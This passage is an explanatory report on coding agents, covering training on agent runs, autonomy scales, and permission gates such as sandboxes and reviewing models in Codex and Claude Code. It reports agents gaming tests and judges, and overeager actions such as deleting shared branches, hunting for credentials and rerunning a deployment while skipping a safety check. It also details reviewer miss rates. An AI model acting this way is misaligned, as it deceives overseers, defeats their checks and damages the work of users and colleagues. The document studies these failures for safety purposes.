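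### Training on agent runs and on users' corrections

Training can build a lesson into the model itself. For coding agents, developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. In the usual set-up, as Gui describes it, developers take a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix and give the model the bug report. The model works through its usual loop, and its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the official fix.

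In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and four of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, so training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

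The same process can train a model to correct itself. *AhaPro* cites a method called SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning to successive attempts at a problem.

Training also makes a weak checker more dangerous, because it can raise f, which the formula treats as fixed. A model in training receives the same reward for wrong work that passes the tests as for right work, so if it happens to find a way to fool the tests, training makes it use that trick more often. Gui argues that agents search for official fixes because they trained on projects whose history still contained those fixes. This would explain why models from different companies use similar commands, but it remains a hypothesis because Gui observed finished models and did not train any.

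The problem remains when a model's judgement replaces the tests. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judging model without making the predictions more accurate.

The effects may extend beyond coding. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

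Users' reactions can supply rewards as well. When a developer accepts an edit, undoes it or types a correction, the harness can record what she did, and the company can use the record in training if its terms allow. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described how it does this for the suggestions that appear as a programmer types. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and staying silent earns nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability q, a suggestion earns on average

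0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

A typed correction contains more information than a click. If the developer writes that the discount should not apply to gift cards, the company could turn her message into a new training task with its own test. She would see no benefit until the company released a new model, so adding the correction to her memory file would help her much sooner.

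Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the user is another checker with her own f. She may accept an edit that works today and breaks next month, or accept a false report because it sounds confident. If users approve work without reading it, training on their approvals rewards work that looks right even when it is wrong.

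## Levels of autonomy and where human-in-the-loop designs fall

Researchers use scales of autonomy to describe how independent an agent is, but the scales measure different things, and few account for whether the user reads the agent's work before approving it. A user who approves work without reading it has in effect let the agent act alone, even though the harness still pauses for approval.

### Scales from automation research

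Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2, 3 and 4, the computer offers all the options, a shortlist and a single suggestion, respectively. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7, the computer acts and then always informs the person. At level 8, it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9, only if it decides to. At level 10, the person has no part in the work. The border between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6.

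Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single number is not enough to describe a system's automation. They assigned a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent gathers and analyses information by itself, but the developer makes the decision.

Driving has its own scale, the SAE J3016 levels. Cihon, Stein and colleagues write in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) that these levels depend on how restricted the car's environment is, who handles the harder driving tasks and who takes over when the system can't continue. A level means little without the conditions it applies to, since a car that drives itself on a dry motorway may need a person to drive in snow.

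### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy. Each is a role for the user, with controls that the agent must provide.

| Level | User's role | Necessary controls | Examples from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand over control, and both see progress | OpenAI Operator |
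| L3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, not just approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approver | The agent requests approval for consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions | Devin, Manus, SWE-agent |
| L5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

If the developer uses an L1 agent to convert the shop's prices to cents, she decides what to convert and in what order. She might highlight a function in the cart and ask the agent to rewrite it. The agent can suggest that an invoice template needs the same change, but it waits for her to accept. It also leaves the rounding rule to her, because an L1 agent avoids decisions that depend on the user's preferences. Feng and colleagues consider this level suitable for high-stakes work and for people who want to learn a skill.

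At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the developer edits it. She handles the database and assigns the invoices and tests to the agent. They work at the same time, and she can take over the invoices if the agent stops making progress.

At L3, the agent does most of the planning and the work. It asks her how rounding should behave and whether any other program reads the database, and learns about the accounting program from her answer. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to take over its work directly.

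An L4 agent chooses a rounding rule itself and carries on. It contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her approval, such as running the conversion on the live database. When it does bring her a choice, it proposes one option for her to confirm, whereas an L3 agent asks her what she wants.

At L5, the agent also converts the live database without asking and works around any obstacles. The developer can read its log and press the off switch. If the agent has already multiplied the live prices by 100 twice, switching it off prevents further damage but doesn't correct the prices.

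An agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, because the same model can do the same task with the same tools at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by taking a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI through all five. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

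Developers can choose any level, but an agent's capability affects which levels work well. An L4 agent has to identify which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. If the agent doesn't classify a command that affects live prices as consequential, it won't request approval before running it.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool, such as one that can change a database.

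Certificates could guide safety testing. Testers might concentrate on long-term planning for an L4 or L5 agent, and on whether an L2 or L3 agent asks for help at the right time. Certificates could also help people combine agents from different companies. A team of only L1 agents, for example, would do nothing, because each would wait for instructions.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it fails, a person or another AI system provides more help in each round, starting with approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. But this makes the level depend on the agent's capability as well as its design. An agent that never consults anyone and fails most of its tasks would not qualify as L5, even though its design gives the user no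 part in the work.

A certificate would also be a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues note that if an L4 agent needs only one simple approval to do what an L5 agent does alone, the risks are similar. To address this, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a profile for a bank's agent that records its autonomy, where it may work, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. In their view, the actions of an autonomous agent that can only read data carry less risk than those of an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

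### Scales that measure something else

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks the AI system's role instead of the user's, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The terms are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the AI system on this scale and to the user on Feng's. People using agents can also be confused about roles, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

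Other scales measure task performance. One, which Cihon and colleagues attribute to METR, runs from tasks that take a few minutes to tasks that take a week or a month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale includes a level for systems that do most tasks independently but need a person for critical decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats this level as equivalent to L2, but the description sounds closer to L3 or L4, so translating between scales is evidently not straightforward.

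In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) separately rate what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. On their permission scale, an A1 agent does single tasks when a person calls it, an A2 agent only gives advice, and an A3 agent carries out whole workflows under supervision. At A4, people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps. At A5, the agent runs within the organisation's policies. An agent's capability level, from C1 to C5, sets an upper limit on its permission level.

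One of the company's agents can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but allow it only A3, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another agent, rated C3, answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment. The company restricts it to advice, or A2, because a wrong choice of equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is in the well.

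Cihon and colleagues rate autonomy by reading the harness's code, without running the agent. They look at the actions the harness permits, its environment, how its agents interact, whether it consults a person and what it records. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. Seven applications received the highest of three autonomy ratings on whether they consult a person. Agreement between the raters was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on actions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The method is cheap and safe, but code cannot show how people respond when an agent consults them.

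*Agents of Chaos* (2026) adopts Mirsky's (2025) scale, on which an L2 agent can complete well-defined subtasks. To reach L3, an agent must also be able to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. On Feng's scale, by contrast, an agent's level falls as it involves the user more.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much the model controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses which path the program takes, which tool to use and with what inputs, and whether to continue. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code.

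These differences produce contradictory ratings for a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs but asks the developer before every command:

| What the scale measures | Rating of the coding agent |
|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Close to L1, the lowest of five levels |
| Permission (Zheng and colleagues) | A3, the middle of five levels |
| Control of the program (Mitchell and colleagues) | Fully autonomous, the highest of five levels |

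Removing the permission prompts would raise the agent's level on Feng's scale but not on Mitchell's. Feng's scale is therefore more useful for comparing how designs involve people, while Mitchell's draws attention to what the agent could do if that involvement failed.

### Where common designs fall

The next table applies Feng's definitions to six common designs. The placements are approximate because each role combines several kinds of control. For example, an agent that asks before every command gives the user an operator's control over actions but does the planning itself.

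| Design | When the agent waits | Closest role for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each tool call | Operator (L1) |
| Plan approval | Before the work starts | Consultant (L3), or collaborator (L2) if the user edits the plan and does part of the work |
| Questions from the agent | When it needs information or a preference | Consultant (L3), or approver (L4) if it asks only when stuck |
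| Approval at a boundary | Before certain actions, such as changing live data | Approver (L4) |
| Monitoring with interruption | Never, unless the user steps in | Consultant (L3) if the user can redirect it, observer (L5) if she can only stop it |
| Review afterwards | Never during the work | Observer (L5) |

Reviewing the work afterwards gives the developer more control if the changes have not yet taken effect, because once the agent has updated the shop, she can only look for damage. If the agent works in a separate copy and she must accept the result before it reaches the shop, her review is also an approval at a boundary.

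The first four designs in the table all put a human in the loop, because the agent waits for a person at some point. But that person may answer 200 prompts in an afternoon or one a week, and may decide the whole plan or only whether to run a single command. "Human in the loop" therefore covers most of Feng's scale. The term comes from several fields that involve a person for different purposes, and one click on "approve" can serve all of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents accidents; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system.

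*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats human oversight as a range. It says that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and recommends a mix of checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. It advises organisations to choose the mix based on each action's risk and reversibility, and to relax approval only after an agent has shown it is reliable.

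Products already cover the whole scale. Staufer and colleagues examined public information on 30 agents at the end of 2025, without testing them. They placed chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business platforms were typically at L1 or L2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but an agent triggered by a data change can run without approval. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

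### Nominal and real autonomy

An agent's design specifies its nominal autonomy, but its real autonomy depends on how people use their controls. If a developer clicks "approve" on every prompt without reading it, the agent acts much as it would with no prompts, only more slowly.

More prompts can therefore mean less oversight. Suppose the price conversion takes 200 actions, ten of which could do serious harm. If the harness asks about all 200 and the developer reads one prompt in ten at random, she will review one dangerous action on average. If it asks only about the dangerous ten, she might read eight. The benefit of asking less often depends on the harness identifying the dangerous actions correctly.

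Hsu and colleagues base their autonomy ratings partly on how people supervise an agent in practice. In their tier T2, a person approves every material action, while in T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. They reclassify a T2 agent as T3 if its approval log shows that reviewers consistently accept its proposals automatically. To judge this, they look at how long reviewers take over each approval and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a good agent's proposals may merit approval. They therefore suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals to measure how many the reviewers catch.

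Even T3 may be too low a rating for an agent whose user approves everything, because a T3 agent signals when a particular case needs attention, while prompts for every action don't show the user which cases do.

Software can also make agents more autonomous than they appear. In the version of AutoGen that Cihon and colleagues studied, an agent whose human-input setting was "always" asked for input after every step. But if the developer had also given it an automatic reply, it could continue after a delay. A user might also talk to one agent that asks for guidance while its subagents work without consulting anyone.

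### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They drew on research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports to examine how the benefits and risks for 14 values change as people give up control. They concluded that greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, and increases the risks to privacy, safety and security.

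The paper's reasoning is clearest on security. As long as developers control the code an agent can use, they can leave out dangerous functions or block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may find ways around these limits that its developers did not foresee. Steps that look safe on their own can also cause harm when combined. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

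Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They favour "semi-autonomous" agents, which leave people some control. They think people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, despite the argument that it would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes a milder position, calling full autonomy in complex real-world settings premature.

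Much of the argument depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell's scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, even a coding agent confined to a sealed test machine. Feng and colleagues think careful development of L5 agents may be justified in such closed environments, and the security argument is weak there because the code can't reach anything outside. But elsewhere in their paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes the sealed agent. That definition makes their conclusion easier to accept but leaves open how much freedom an agent should have inside its constraints.

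*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) instead interprets the position as opposition to agents that set or change their own objectives. It points out that an agent could adjust its objectives within limits without being fully autonomous, though it may be hard to tell where full autonomy begins.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that autonomous agents carry risks but defends agents that act within a delegated scope, prove their identity and have legal duties to the people they represent. It mainly argues that enforceable limits can replace some direct supervision, rather than that agents should be fully autonomous.

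Human involvement does not always reduce risk. Feng and colleagues suggest that users could introduce errors if the material is too complex for them to understand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a human in the loop is often impractical, and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without human approval but has a tested way to stop safely may be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person. They give the example of card-fraud systems, which must accept or decline a payment within milliseconds. These systems show that reducing human involvement does not always increase risk, but because they follow preset rules, they do not show that unlimited autonomy is safe.

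The 2026 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argues that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. If so, a semi-autonomous agent could gradually become more autonomous in practice without any change to its design. The paper recommends supporting supervisors, for example with breaks and regular practice at doing the work unaided, rather than giving agents more freedom.

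## Permission to act: human approval, sandboxes and reviewing models

After the price conversion is finished, the developer types "Clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on her machine, and others, called remote branches, are on a server she shares with her colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that received this request, listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

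This was an overeager action, a step that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving. Another agent in Anthropic's examples hit a login error and searched settings files for other credentials it could use. A third was told to "cancel my job", found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's. When a safety check failed before a deployment, another agent ran the command again with an option that skips the check.

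Agents also make honest mistakes about what an action affects, such as assuming a shared branch is their own. In either case, the harness can use any of four kinds of gate to stop the tool call before it runs.

| Gate | What it goes by | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The name of the tool or the text of the command | Whether this use of the command fits the request |
| Sandbox | The files and networks the action tries to reach | Whether a change inside the boundary is a good one |
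| Permission prompt | A person's reading of the proposed action | Anything the prompt leaves out or the person overlooks |
| Reviewing model | The user's request and the action, read together | Facts missing from the text it receives |

### Fixed rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching action run immediately, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule opens a permission prompt. If no rule applies and the user has chosen Manual mode, the agent can read files in the project but needs approval for edits, web searches and most commands, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. The prompt shows the command with a short description. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves a permanent allow rule for that repository. The same answer for a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

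Rules are fast and predictable, and deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. But a rule that matches "git push", the command that sends changes to a shared repository, applies equally to a finished fix and a broken one. It can also fail to match the same command written another way.

Broad allow rules are a bigger problem. A rule that permits every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One user had given standing approval to a command that starts another Codex agent without a sandbox or approval prompts.

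### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, however the agent words it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands Codex runs on a developer's machine can by default write only to the current workspace and cannot use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model's judgement. Some folders inside the workspace remain read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history. If the agent ruins the invoices, the developer can restore an earlier version she has saved there.

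She could therefore let the agent convert the prices in a sandbox without reading its commands. But the sandbox would not detect wrong conversions, and it would stop the agent from downloading a package that the tests need. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability.

Codex asks for approval when the agent needs to cross the boundary. A person can judge whether an action fits the task, which neither a rule nor a sandbox can do. But frequent requests are tiresome, and Trębacz and colleagues describe users who responded by switching to full access, writing overly broad rules or approving commands they did not understand. Each response weakens the protection the prompts were meant to provide.

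### Codex Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which keeps the sandbox and replaces the person at its boundary with a second Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

```
10,000 actions
    9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review
      720 go to the reviewing model
          713 approved
            7 refused
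                4 continue by a safer route
                3 stop and ask the user
```

With manual approval, all 720 boundary crossings would have interrupted the user. Auto-review interrupted the user three times, a 240-fold reduction. The ratio will differ with other work and other sandbox settings. Much of the convenience comes from the sandbox, which let 93% of the actions run without review.

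According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer works from a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions outright. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

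OpenAI gives this job to a separate model call because the main agent's goal of finishing the task can push it to treat the boundary as an obstacle. After a refusal, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It has to find a materially safer way or ask the user. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews.

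The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry as well and can refuse it if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic had introduced its own version, auto mode, a month earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview on 24 March. It does not require a sandbox, so it has to sort the actions itself, which it does in three tiers:

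1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's allow rules cover, except that auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one for all Python commands.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
3. The remaining actions go to a reviewing model. These include most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

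The review has two stages. The model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

This reviewer receives less text than OpenAI's. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. It does not get the agent's messages, in which the agent might argue for the action, or the tool outputs, through which prompt injection usually enters. The reviewer therefore lacks some facts, such as whether an agent trying to cancel job abc123 found that ID in a search or made it up.

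Anthropic tried other combinations before settling on this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because its input did not include the requests.

A subagent receives its assignment from the main agent in the place where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer given only the subagent's history would treat everything in the assignment as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent starts. It also reviews the subagent's actions as they happen and again when the subagent finishes.

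When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. An agent blocked from deleting the remote branches might list them and ask the developer which ones she meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Some runs, such as those a script starts overnight, have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this, and the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. Long jobs are now less likely to stop because of a few mistaken refusals, but the limits no longer halt an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions.

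### Needless stops and missed dangers

Any gate of this kind can block an action that was fine or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic measured both errors for auto mode in March, using 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| Version of the reviewer | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
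|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut needless blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had blocked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions in the sample. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

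OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of boundary crossings that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and missed the other 9.7%. This miss rate does not show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, whereas Anthropic took its from real sessions.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if few safe actions are blocked. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in 10,000 actions auto mode with both stages would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. With the first stage alone, 99 out of 100 would be. If every block interrupted the developer, she would soon start approving blocked actions without checking them. Returning the refusal to the agent makes a mistaken block much less disruptive, since the agent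 usually needs only one retry.

The more often an agent retries, the more likely an imperfect reviewer is to approve something dangerous. Both companies therefore limit how many times the reviewer can refuse an agent before the harness intervenes.

Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action. OpenAI cautions that Auto-review covers only requests to act outside the sandbox, can make mistakes and does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

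Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with a test in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default more widely. It says that from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) was already describing that version on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose a different mode.

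### Reversibility and reach

The same error rates can be acceptable for one action and reckless for another. Suppose that an action has a probability q of being one the user would reject, that it would then cause a loss L, and that a check costs c and catches a share r of bad actions. On average, the check is worth its cost if

q × r × L > c

Suppose a person takes one minute to check an action and always catches a bad one. If a bad edit takes two minutes to undo, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad edit is above 50%. If deleting the wrong branches would set the developer's colleagues back a day of work, or 480 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the chance of that mistake is above 0.2%. If the person catches only one bad action in seven, the threshold for deleting branches rises to about 1.5%.

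L depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how many people or systems it affects. Anthropic used both factors in a scale for grading harm. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Anthropic had a model apply this scale to sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so they may have done different kinds of work in each.

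Auto mode's default rules follow the same logic. They block changes to live databases, the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and force pushes, which overwrite a branch's shared history. They allow an agent to delete jobs it created earlier in the session. Sometimes the text of a command is not enough to judge it, so the harness has to check the circumstances. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it. It also checks whether a push goes to a public or private repository, since a push that may be routine to the team's own repository would leak the code if it went to a public one.

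A clear request from the user can lift many of these blocks. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. For a few actions, including sending private data outside the organisation, no request is enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

For the price conversion, edits to the developer's own copy hardly need a gate, but changes to the live database clearly do. Pushing the edits to the shared repository is harder to judge, because colleagues may start using them before anyone finds a mistake. The March version of auto mode blocked direct pushes to a repository's main branch. The current version allows them by default but still checks their content. A developer who wants to approve each push can add an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

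She can also type "don't push until I've looked at it". The reviewing model treats this as a reason to block a push until she lifts the restriction. But the model rereads her instruction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

### What guides practitioners' decisions

People who use these agents at work also consider how much an agent can access and whether its actions can be undone. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. More than 80% were also more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment or if its access had clear bounds.

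By contrast, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Majorities would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). One interviewee asks the agent to justify a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, so that users don't have to work this out themselves.

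Fit with the task mattered about as much as deletion. When a request did not match what they had asked for, 67.3% of participants were less willing to approve it. Permission settings are poor at capturing whether an action fits the task. One interviewee asked an agent to change one project but had given it access to the whole workspace, and the agent used that access to change other projects too.

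These answers describe what people believe they do. The participants were volunteers, and they chose their answers from options based on the interviews. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default, so people probably make many of these decisions with less thought than their stated criteria imply.

Writing rules in advance may not stop an agent from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a reviewing model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the work, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

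A refusal can also be ambiguous. During a debugging session, one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits those refusals were meant to set. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to opening that file or to anything that requires the password, and a plain "no" doesn't show which. Claude Code now lets users attach a comment to a refusal, and the agent receives the comment as the reason before it continues. If the user refuses one of the main agent's requests without a comment, the turn ends.

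## When agents ask, and how people plan with them and interrupt them

An agent that has permission to act may still not know what the user wants. Suppose the agent converting the shop's prices to cents has to take 15% off an item that costs $2.50. The new price is 212.5 cents, and the agent must decide what to do with the half cent. The developer has already allowed it to edit the file, so no permission prompt will appear.

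The agent can ask her, or the two could have agreed on a rounding rule in a plan. She can also correct the agent partway through, or take over and write the rounding function herself. After any of these, some of the agent's information is out of date.

| Exchange | What the agent should keep | What it should discard or check again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks a question | The answer, and work that does not depend on it | Its own guess and anything built on it |
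| The two agree a plan | The approved version, with the user's edits | Earlier drafts |
| The person redirects the work | Finished work that still fits the request | Code, tests and notes that follow from the old request |
| The person takes over and hands back | The goal and the person's changes | Its record of files or web pages from before the handover |

Harnesses usually add a correction to the end of the history, so the agent still reads the outdated material on later calls. Stating what the correction replaces therefore makes it clearer. Any subagents need the correction too, because they are working from assignments written before it.

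### When a question is worth asking

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) analysed this decision for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

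The same reasoning gives a simple rule for agents. Suppose an assumption is wrong with probability q, following a wrong assumption costs W minutes of rework, and interrupting the user costs c minutes. Going ahead costs qW on average. Asking costs c, if the user gives a clear answer. The agent should therefore ask when

q × W > c

If there is a 20% chance (q) that the agent has picked the wrong rounding rule, a wrong choice means 30 minutes of rework (W), and asking means a 3-minute interruption (c), then going ahead leads to an average of 6 minutes of rework, while asking takes 3 minutes. Asking is better when q is above c/W, which is 10% here.

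Horvitz's version has a second threshold because LookOut could also do nothing. An agent has the same option with work that nobody requested, such as updating the accounting program. Suppose the update would save the developer 10 minutes if she wants it and waste 30 if she doesn't. If p is the chance that she wants it, she loses an average of 10p minutes if the agent leaves the program alone, 30(1 − p) if it updates the program without asking, and 3 if it asks. The agent should leave the program alone if p is below 30%, ask if p is between 30% and 90%, and update it without asking if p is higher.

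Poor calibration, meaning estimates of q that do not match how often the agent is wrong, can reverse the decision. If the agent puts the risk at 5% when it is really 20%, it calculates an average loss of only 1.5 minutes, so it doesn't ask and loses 6 minutes on average. If it puts the risk at 20% when it is really 2%, it takes 3 minutes of the developer's time to avoid an average loss of 0.6. Unclear answers also weaken the case for asking. At a 20% risk, if the reply settles the matter only half the time, asking saves 3 minutes on average, which is no more than the time it takes.

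A late question saves less because some of the rework is already unavoidable. If the agent has done a fraction f of the work, asking is worthwhile only when

q × (1 − f) × W > c

In the example, the question breaks even halfway through and costs more than it saves after that.

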